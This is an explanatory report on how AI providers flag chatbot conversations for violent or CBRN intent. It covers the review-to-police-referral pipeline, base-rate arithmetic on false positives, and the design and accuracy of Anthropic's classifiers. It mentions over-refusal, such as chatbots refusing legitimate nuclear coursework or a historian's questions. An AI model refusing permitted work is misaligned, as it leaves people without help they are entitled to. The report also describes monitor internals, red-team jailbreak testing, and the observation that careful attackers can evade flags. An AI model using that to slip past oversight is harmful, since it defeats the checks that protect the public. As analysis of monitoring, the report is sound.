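# False positives and disparate impact when AI providers monitor users for weapons-related intent

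## What do AI providers monitor for, and what counts as a wrong flag?

AI companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), scan users' conversations with their chatbots. Between them, they look for malware, fraud, sexual material involving children and much else. They also look for signs that a user is planning to shoot, stab or bomb somebody, or wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When software finds such a sign, it flags the conversation or account, meaning that it marks it as possibly dangerous. The company may then do nothing, block an answer, close the account or report the user to the police.

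A false positive is a harmless person or conversation that the company treats as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses. Part of OpenAI's current system grew out of a false negative. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier died in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and seven bystanders were injured. OpenAI later found in its records that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The company then set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts its investigators to worrying activity among some 800 million weekly users, according to a New York Times report that also ran in The Star as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*.

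### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process most clearly, starting with the model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. These refusals require no flag or human review, but they can still be mistaken. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

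Automated detection tools run alongside the model. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Others are reasoning models, language models that work through a case in steps before reaching a verdict. Hash-matching compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones, and blocklists catch listed items. OpenAI applies these tools to behavior as well as text, and looks for patterns over long conversations because a message that is harmless alone can be part of a worrying series. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next so that ChatGPT answers more carefully. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in the company's own evaluations. That is a good score, but presumably some summaries contained errors, which could carry over into a user's later chats.

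Trained staff then read the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can pick up a signal without capturing the intent behind it. A reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers decide separately whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the account warrants a report to the police. They decided that one user had broken the rules but that the account did not warrant a police report. Eight months later, that user killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. How much care each case gets is uncertain. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that faces millions of messages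 and cannot keep up.

If the reviewer finds a bannable offense, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Most cases end there and involve only the company and the user. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI added a lighter and more automatic penalty. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

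A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI does not list the criteria there. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that such research generally involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they appear to have the means to follow through.

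OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A report that a company makes on its own initiative is called a referral, and the level of apparent risk that prompts one is the referral threshold. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the hard cases. OpenAI has loosened its criteria so that the user need not have named a target, a weapon or a date. This change should catch more real plans but, other things equal, it will also lead OpenAI to refer more people who had no plan.

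OpenAI handles self-harm differently from threats to others. In September 2025 it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* likewise reports that OpenAI directs people who threaten themselves to hotlines, while threats against others go to human reviewers and possibly the police.

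Referrals also differ from responses to legal demands, where the authorities initiate contact. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, whereas the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter alone.

A user who has lost an account can appeal, and OpenAI says it will reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns in *Transparency & content moderation* that it may penalize users who misuse the complaints process.

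Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation, and can run several at once during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a positive result can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Account penalties range from a warning to termination. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together to detect conduct that looks innocent in any single interaction.

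Anthropic has published less about its contact with the police. It makes an exception to its confidentiality rules for an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that the July 2026 version for consumer accounts clarifies when the company may share data with third parties. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the public still has no account of who at Anthropic decides on a referral, how fast, or against what threshold. Brinsa is a commentator working from press reports and company policies, but the complaint looks fair when one compares Anthropic's pages with OpenAI's.

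Google also combines automated systems with human review. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users when it confirms a violation, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions, which users may appeal. For developers who build on Gemini, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, authorized employees may assess flagged material and "confirm or correct" the software's classification. On its cloud platform, Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and its staff may ask the customer for an explanation, a step that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default when they use Google's ordinary models, so whether an employee ever reads a flagged prompt depends partly on the contract.

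### Intent and content

With violence by an individual, the company tries to work out what the user intends, which is often unclear from the text alone. Five days before the Las Vegas explosion, the soldier asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite, a dynamite-like material, he could legally buy and what caliber of gun would set it off. Someone planning an afternoon at a shooting range might ask the same things. But he also asked which phones can be activated without personal information, and the questions look bad in combination.

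A chatbot conversation gives a reviewer more information than a search query does. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team and earlier at Google, made this point to the New York Times, calling a bare search for how to bomb something "extremely cryptic". He said the typical false positives in chatbot conversations are people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how the chatbot responds.

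For CBRN weapons, providers mostly monitor for dangerous content, regardless of who asks. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear topics with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The agency's staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Because the indicators sort conversations by subject, a curious student who pressed for weapon-design details would be flagged just as a smuggler would, and Anthropic would count both flags as correct. One argument for this is that a working design does its damage if it reaches even one wrong person, and few people have a legitimate need for one. Anthropic can make exceptions for those few, since it allows some users to access models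 without the classifiers that block dangerous output.

Mistakes in content-based monitoring also look different. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic's classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. The company's summarization step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as talk about current affairs, so correcting the mistake didn't require guessing at anyone's motive.

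The boundary between the two approaches is shifting, because content rules now cover some ordinary violence. Under the October 2026 changes, ChatGPT gives every user less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. OpenAI says the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT also withholds practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Some refusals therefore stop counting as errors. If ChatGPT refuses a historian of school shootings under the limits on mass-attack details, the system has worked as designed, even though the historian still goes without the information.

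### Measuring the errors

Suppose a company screens 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly dangerous. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and 20 is surely far too high for real traffic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations or users that are dangerous (here 20 in 1,000, or 2%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous (18 of 67, or about 27%).

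People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. In this example, the system flags 5% of harmless conversations, yet nearly three in four of its flags are wrong. An ordinary user who wants to know the odds of being flagged needs the false-positive rate. A reviewer assessing a flagged conversation needs the precision, as does a police officer deciding how seriously to take a call.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system labels correctly, is less useful than it sounds. It is 94.9% in the table, but a system that never flagged anything would score 98%. The mix of cases also affects published scores. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a sensitivity of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2% on synthetic prompts, which is possible only if roughly three quarters of those prompts were concerning. That share must be far lower in live use, where Anthropic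 describes nuclear conversations as rare.

### Wrong about what?

Filling in the table's row for dangerous conversations requires a standard for what counts as dangerous. At least three are in use, usually without a name. Under the rule test, a conversation is dangerous if the text broke the company's rules. Under the intent test, it is dangerous if the user really means to hurt someone. Under the attack test, it is dangerous if the user would have carried out an attack had nobody stepped in.

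A writer might ask for a short story in which a student builds a pipe bomb, and insist that the steps be accurate. OpenAI trains its model to refuse usable instructions of this kind, so a flag on the request is correct by the rule test. The writer means no harm and will attack nobody, so the same flag is a false positive by the intent and attack tests. The choice of test also changes the software's precision on the same 67 flagged conversations discussed earlier. If 18 broke a rule, precision is 27% by the rule test. If only 4 came from people who meant harm, it is 6% by the intent test, and if only one of those people would have attacked, it is 1.5% by the attack test.

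A ban is judged by the rule test, while OpenAI's standard for referrals, imminent and credible risk, is an attempt to apply the intent test and the attack test in advance. Banning a user can therefore be correct even when referring the same user is wrong. Any false-positive figure needs to be reported with the action it covers and the test used to judge whether flags were correct.

The tests also differ in how far anyone can check them. Reviewers can settle the rule test by reading the text, as Google's employees do when they confirm or correct a classification. Intent is harder to check. Zadig, who favors acting on threats, concedes that a company cannot determine "what's happening behind the keyboard". If the police intervene and no attack follows, the attack test may be impossible to settle, because a prevented attack looks the same as one that nobody was ever going to carry out.

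The available public figures mostly reflect the rule test. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, a success rate of about 11%. In the previous half-year, according to Anthropic, users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, or around 3%. The rise might reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviewers or a different mix of cases. These totals cover all bans, including those for opening an account from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not report weapons cases separately. They also don't give an error rate for bans in general, because the reversals omit wrongly banned users who never appeal.

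### What an error costs

Wrongly refusing to answer is the least harmful mistake, because the user can rephrase or look elsewhere. It still does some harm, as in Anthropic's example of a chatbot that refuses to help with legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering. Real-time CBRN filters produce mainly this kind of error, because their main purpose is to block answers. Wrongly judging that a user has violent intent can do much more harm.

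Losing an account is worse, partly because OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts, and Google may restrict the whole Google account, which for many people also holds their mail and files. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though the type of violation may limit what they can export. It has also told users that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, so if the ban is wrong, the parents receive a false accusation against their child.

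Once a provider refers a user to the police, it no longer controls what happens. OpenAI has cited the distress of a police interrogation as a reason for caution about reports that might prove unfounded. It lets users appeal bans but describes no appeal against referrals, and it is hard to see what an appeal would achieve after the police have contacted the user. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Claude user in San Francisco who wrote that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic had banned him, but by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him, as Brinsa recounts.

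The most serious consequence of a flag is arrest. In Florida, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat and an employee read it. The company judged the threat credible and told the police, and deputies arrested her. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge for making a written threat of violence (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The charge concerns what she wrote, so the court may never have to decide whether she would have carried out the threat.

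## How often is a flag wrong when attackers are very rare?

When software alone raises a flag, the flag is wrong nearly every time. Very few of a chatbot's users are preparing an attack, so even a tiny error rate among the rest produces far more wrong flags than right ones. Human review and investigation can greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong, but how much depends on whether the staff learn anything the software didn't have.

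### The arithmetic

Precision is the probability that a flagged user is dangerous. With D for dangerous and F for flagged, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(D | F) = P(D and F) / P(F)

The top of the fraction is the share of all users who are both dangerous and flagged, which is the base rate times the sensitivity. The bottom is the share of all users who get a flag for any reason. It includes the same dangerous users, plus the harmless ones whom the software flags by mistake. Writing this out gives Bayes' theorem:

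precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 of those users are preparing an attack, and that the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 900 attackers and about 900,000 harmless people, so its precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, is about 0.1%.

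A reviewer would have to open about a thousand flagged conversations to find one attacker. Even if the software caught all 1,000 attackers, only 0.11% of its flags would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in a million.

These figures cover a single screening of the users. If the company screened everyone weekly, and the software's mistakes were random each time, about 5% of harmless users, or some 46 million people, would receive at least one wrong flag within a year. The true total is probably lower, because the mistakes are unlikely to be random. A crime novelist who triggers the software this week will probably trigger it next week too, so the same people get flagged repeatedly.

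### What review and investigation add

Suppose staff read all the flagged conversations and pass 80% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless users on to investigators. The investigators look into those cases and refer 80% of the attackers and 2% of the harmless users among them to the police.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 899,999,000 | 0.0001% |
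| After the software | 900 | about 900,000 | 0.1% |
| After human review | 720 | about 9,000 | 7.4% |
| After investigation | 576 | about 180 | 76% |

Three in four referrals are now correct, up from one in a thousand, but 424 attackers are missed. The software misses 100, the reviewers dismiss 180 and the investigators drop 144. Adding a stage of this kind can only increase the number missed, because nobody looks again at the people an earlier stage let go.

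The improvement is easier to follow in odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by its likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The ratios are 900 for the software, 80 for the reviewers and 40 for the investigators, and their product is 2.88 million. The odds start at 1 to 900,000 and end at 3.2 to 1, which is equivalent to the 76% in the table.

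But a company can multiply the stages' false positive rates like this only if their errors are independent. A harmless user whom the software wrongly flags must be no more likely than any other harmless user to be wrongly flagged by the reviewer, and then by the investigator. That is unlikely when all of them judge the same text. If the software flags a realistic, first-person fictional murder plot because it looks like a plan, it will look like a plan to a human reader too.

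Suppose the investigators have only the conversation to go on, and refer half of the 9,000 harmless users instead of 2%. Precision would fall from 76% to about 11%, because they would refer 4,500 harmless people along with 576 attackers. The company could still say that it had three stages and that trained staff had checked every case twice. Human review has the same weakness, because the reviewers also start from the text that the software flagged. If they passed on 10% of harmless users rather than 1%, precision after review would be 0.8% instead of 7.4%.

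An investigation is therefore most useful when it brings in new facts, such as whether the user has the means to carry out a threat. This protects most innocent users from a wrongful referral, but they lose some of their privacy, because staff have to find out more about each of the 9,000 to clear nearly all of them.

The workload also makes the example an imperfect model of a real company. At five minutes each, reading 900,900 conversations would take about 75,000 hours, or a week's work for nearly 1,900 people. The Pulitzer Center described OpenAI's team as tiny, so either the real software flags far fewer people or staff never read most of the flags. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter also suggest that its process passes on fewer cases than the example's, which produces 756 referrals even if the mistakes are independent.

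### If attackers are more common, or rarer

The figure of 1,000 attackers is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table varies the number of attackers among the 900 million while keeping every error rate the same.

| Attackers | After the software | After review | After investigation with new facts | After investigation of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 24% | 1.3% |
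| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 76% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 44% | 97% | 56% |

Even a company that knew its error rates exactly would not know which row of the table applied to it. The right row also depends on what counts as dangerous. More people intend harm than would carry out an attack, so a test for intent belongs further down the table than a test for attacks.

Research on suicide shows the same effect with measured base rates. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of software that predicts who will die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. They then calculated the precision of a hypothetical tool at different base rates, keeping its likelihood ratio at 10, slightly better than the pooled results. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a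 year, the tool's precision was 0.1%. Among patients discharged after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, it was 17%. For predicting repeat self-harm among those patients, 16% of whom harm themselves again, it was 66%.

Companies can improve precision without better software by screening a group in which danger is more common. But they can also overestimate precision if they test their software on such a group and then use it where danger is rarer. Some of the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed used samples in which about half the people had the outcome being predicted. One such study, of 600 children treated in emergency departments, reported a precision of 90%. If that tool were equally good at separating cases from non-cases in a population where 1.5% of people harm themselves in a year, its precision would be about 14%. An AI company can similarly overestimate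 its classifier's precision in ordinary use by testing it on a set full of dangerous prompts.

### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists made this argument about personality tests in the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955) wrote in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. In the worked example, a company that knew only the base rate would treat every user as harmless and make 1,000 mistakes, one for each attacker. The software makes about 900,100 mistakes, so by this standard the company would do better to switch it off.

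If the investigators bring in new facts, the full process makes 604 mistakes (180 wrongful referrals and 424 missed attackers), which is fewer than doing nothing. If they only reread the text, it makes about 4,900, which is again more than doing nothing. This count treats a missed attacker and a wrongly referred novelist as equal mistakes, which few people would accept, but it is a useful check on any claim that a system is accurate.

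Computer security has the same problem, because break-ins are rare among the millions of events that a network records. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If software flagged all of those records and also wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does.

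He found no computer security experiments on how people respond to false alarms, but research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. Security specialists have long known that an intruder does best to try to get around an alarm during a site's normal operation, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off. In the worked example, a reviewer who reads 100 flagged conversations a day meets an attacker about once every ten working days, so the assumption that reviewers recognize 80% of attackers looks optimistic.

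A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but it then misses more attackers. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with lie-detector tests of an imaginary government workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they use a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Precision rises from 0.5% to only about 5%. The calculation assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supported.

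The National Research Council compared polygraph screening with medicine, where doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests. They can do so because the test is far more accurate than the polygraph, or because a better test exists for patients who test positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, so the council advised that agencies, if they used the polygraph for screening at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. For an AI company, the equivalent of the better test would be an investigation that draws on more than the chat.

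The report also warned that spies have both the motive and the resources to learn how to beat the test. The same is presumably true of careful attackers, who can avoid stating a purpose or not use the chatbot at all. So the 90% sensitivity in the worked example might hold for careless attackers but not for the most capable ones.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials became interested in data mining, the search of large databases for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, objected that the base rate of terrorists is so low that a 99% accurate test, applied to 300 million Americans, would name about 3 million innocent people. They also argued that there was too little data to learn from. Credit-card companies train their software on thousands of known frauds a year, while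 major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. Retailers that use data mining to choose whom to send advertisements are wrong more than 90% of the time, but each mistake wastes perhaps a dollar and a moment of somebody's attention. A mistake in a terrorism investigation does far more harm.

Jonas and Harper's most striking case is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, compiled shortly after the September 11 attacks. His search relied partly on ethnicity and religion and produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. More than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers. But hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on it as in the general population, so it would have been extremely useful for deciding whom to investigate first. Jonas and Harper answer that Asher made the list when everybody already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.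 Their objection seems right, because a pattern that fits the last attack may not fit the next one.

They preferred to start with known suspects and follow their connections, as investigators could have done before September 11 with two men already linked to al-Qaeda. This approach starts from a much higher base rate. A company also starts from a much higher base rate when it investigates an account after a warning from the user's family.

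Taipale, a technology-policy researcher, replied to them in the US Senate a month later. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he accepted the arithmetic for a single test. He calculated that software with 99.9% accuracy would pick out 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists in the US population, along with about 300,000 innocent people. But he called it naive to assume anyone would run one test on one database and then punish everybody it picked out. Real systems, he argued, begin with a higher-risk group and screen it in stages, collecting more data only on those who remain. He added that software could make up for the shortage of attacks to learn from by looking for the steps that come before one, such as buying weapons or watching a target, which are far more common.

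Taipale's reply is fair, and it describes much of what OpenAI now does, but it is weaker when applied to a lone chatbot user. Many harmless people also buy weapons or ask about them, so software that is good at spotting preparation may still be bad at spotting attackers. Taipale also relied on links between people to find terrorists whom an earlier stage had missed, since a confirmed member of a group leads to the others. Someone who plans alone and confides only in a chatbot has no such links. Taipale also said that early research on models of staged systems looked good, but that real systems needed more study.

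The two sides were closer on what a flag is for. Taipale wanted it to start an inquiry, never to prove guilt or automatically trigger a serious penalty, which is close to the National Research Council's advice on the polygraph. They differed over whether a statistical pattern can ever justify suspicion. Jonas and Harper argued that the behavior must fit a pattern of planning and no common pattern of lawful life, a condition they thought terrorism data would never meet. Taipale answered that suspicion always rests on probabilities, and that the strength of the evidence matters, not whether a computer or a police officer noticed it. A chatbot user who asks how to make a bomb and names a target might meet even Jonas and Harper's condition, but one who only asks about ammunition would not.

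### When low precision is good enough

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, applied the argument to suicide prediction. It covered 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models classified people well overall, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or less. The review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

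Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how precise a model must be for a health system to use it cost-effectively. They compared two treatments for patients whom a model marks as high-risk. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs about $96 per patient and reduces suicide attempts by 17%, while a course of cognitive behavioral therapy costs about $1,088 and reduces them by 53%. The safety plan and calls were cost-effective if at least 0.07% of the marked patients would otherwise die by suicide, and the therapy was cost-effective if at least 0.2% would. Several existing models were accurate enough, including some that the earlier review had counted as failures.

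In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue more generally that low precision may not matter if a high-risk label does the patient no harm and the help has other benefits, though they accept that many false alarms can make staff stop paying attention. Spittal and colleagues still judge the software too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment, and would instead offer every patient who has self-harmed an assessment and aftercare. Mistakenly phoning someone to offer help does less harm than mistakenly sending a police officer to their door, so an AI company that uses this defense has to show that its own response is as mild as the phone call.

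A simple rule captures the difference. Suppose that a user is dangerous with probability p. Acting against a dangerous user brings a benefit B, compared with leaving them alone, and acting against a harmless user brings a cost C. The expected benefit of acting is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Acting pays when

pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (B + C)

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), with H, the harm of treating a healthy person, in place of C. This form is easier to think about, because B/C is the number of wrongful actions one would accept for each correct one. Someone who would accept nine needs at least a 10% probability that the action is correct.

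The ratios in the next table are invented, but their order is reasonable. A warning message does almost no harm to an innocent user. A ban does more harm and may not do much good, since the person loses only one tool and can carry on without it. A police visit has the best chance of stopping an attack, but it does by far the most harm to an innocent person.

| Action | Wrongful actions accepted for each correct one | Threshold | Where the worked example passes it |
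|---|---|---|---|
| Warning message | 10,000 | 0.01% | After the software (0.1%) |
| Ban | 100 | 1% | After human review (7.4%) |
| Police visit | 10 | 9% | After investigation (76%, or 11% on the same text) |

So a company could reasonably show a warning based on an automated flag that is wrong 999 times in 1,000, but it could not defend a ban on the same evidence. These conclusions depend on the base rate. If only 100 users are preparing an attack, precision after review is 0.8%, which is too low for a ban, and an investigation that only rereads the text raises it to 1.3%, which is far too low for a police visit.

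They are just as sensitive to the value of a correct referral, about which reasonable people will disagree. Ten wrongful visits for each attacker reached may seem too few to accept when the attacker would have killed several people. Someone who would accept 100 has a threshold of about 1% and would send the police straight after human review. By that standard, the investigation does more harm than good, even though it raises precision tenfold, because 144 of the roughly 9,000 people it drops are attackers. That is 1.6%, which is above the threshold. The break-even point is about 61 wrongful visits for each correct one. Anyone who would accept more than that should prefer to skip the investigation and make 9,720 referrals instead of 756, although the rule does not account for the extra work this would give the police.

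A company can usually investigate further before it decides. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for doctors. Below the lower one a doctor should not treat the patient, above the upper one the doctor should treat, and in between it is worth ordering a test. An AI company could similarly dismiss a case, refer it, or investigate it when it falls in between. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies similar reasoning to hackers. Acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, so it analyzes policies of waiting before responding. Waiting works well when a hacker is likely to set off more alarms, but it is much riskier when the next signal could be the attack.

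For CBRN weapons, the benefit of stopping the right person is far greater, but this affects the decision to block an answer differently from the decision to call the police. Wrongly blocking an answer wastes some of a chemistry student's time. If blocking a real weapon-builder does a million times as much good as that does harm, blocking is justified when the chance that the user is an attacker is above one in a million, which is roughly the share of attackers among all users in the worked example. People who ask for weapon designs are surely more likely to be attackers than the average user, so the company should block everyone who asks, without judging their intent. This is a good argument for filtering by content.

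The greater harm from CBRN weapons does not so easily justify referrals on weaker evidence, because people building them are also much rarer than people planning shootings. Suppose there are 10 of them instead of 1,000, and that reaching one is worth 100 times as much as reaching someone planning a shooting. With the same error rates, precision after human review drops from 7.4% to 0.08%, while the threshold for a police visit drops from 9% to 0.1%. The evidence after review falls just short for both shootings and CBRN weapons, because the greater harm and the greater rarity cancel out. A company that wants to refer CBRN cases on weaker evidence has to argue that the harm grows faster than the number of culprits shrinks, or that its software makes fewer mistakes on this subject. The second may well be true, since harmless people discuss guns far more often than they ask how to enrich uranium.

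Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting, which is an easy mistake to make when applying the rule here. If p is the probability that a user means harm, B has to allow for the chance that the user would never have acted. If p is the probability of an attack, it already includes that chance, and allowing for it again in B makes referral look less worthwhile than it is.

The rule also needs a trustworthy probability, but a flag is only a yes or a no. A score of 5% is trustworthy if about 5% of the people who receive it turn out to be dangerous, a property called calibration. Suicide researchers seldom check calibration, even though they have thousands of deaths to check their scores against. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers had tested calibration for only 15 of 167 models. They also found five models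 that predicted well on new data, which is more encouraging than the earlier reviews. An AI company has far fewer attacks to learn from, so a reviewer's estimate of 5% may be little more than a guess.

Finally, the wrongly referred user bears most of C, while the possible victims of an attack receive most of B. The company makes the decision, and its interests differ from those of both groups. A missed attack can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while a wrongful referral may never become public. A company that weighed only its own interests would set the referral threshold too low, even if it got every probability right.

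## How accurate are the classifiers now in use?

Most published figures concern CBRN filters, and far fewer concern software that looks for violent intent. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's CBRN filter refused about 1 query in 2,000, so it wrongly refused at most about 1 harmless query in 2,000. That rate is low, but we can't tell from it what share of the refusals were wrong, and it doesn't apply to flags on people who seem to be planning a shooting. For other kinds of harm, the most informative tests use invented messages about fraud and bullying, and the records of a fictional company.

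### Anthropic's CBRN filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a constitution, a written description of harmful and harmless content. Language models write example conversations that fit the description, and the classifiers learn from those. In the version that Sharma and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one classifier reads the user's prompt, a second reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange.

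Sharma and colleagues tested the filters on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few added refusals, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.24 and 0.59 points.

The second classifier received Claude's answer without the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer that made sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together. They then split the system into two stages so that it needed less computation.

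The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers inside Claude while it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. It costs almost nothing to run, so it can check every exchange. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

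final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic can set a low threshold for the first-stage probe because a high score only sends an exchange to a second check. In the trial, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refused fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged exchanges.

Two features of the probe's training reduce false alarms. The probe averages its score over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one alarming word in a harmless answer is not enough to trigger it. The training also penalizes the probe heavily for a confident alarm on harmless text, because in live use a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

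Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system scored conversations without acting on them, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The next table compares the system with three earlier designs. The table's last column comes from a separate exercise, in which paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted each method that worked on more than five of the questions as a serious failure.

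| System | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 5.1 |

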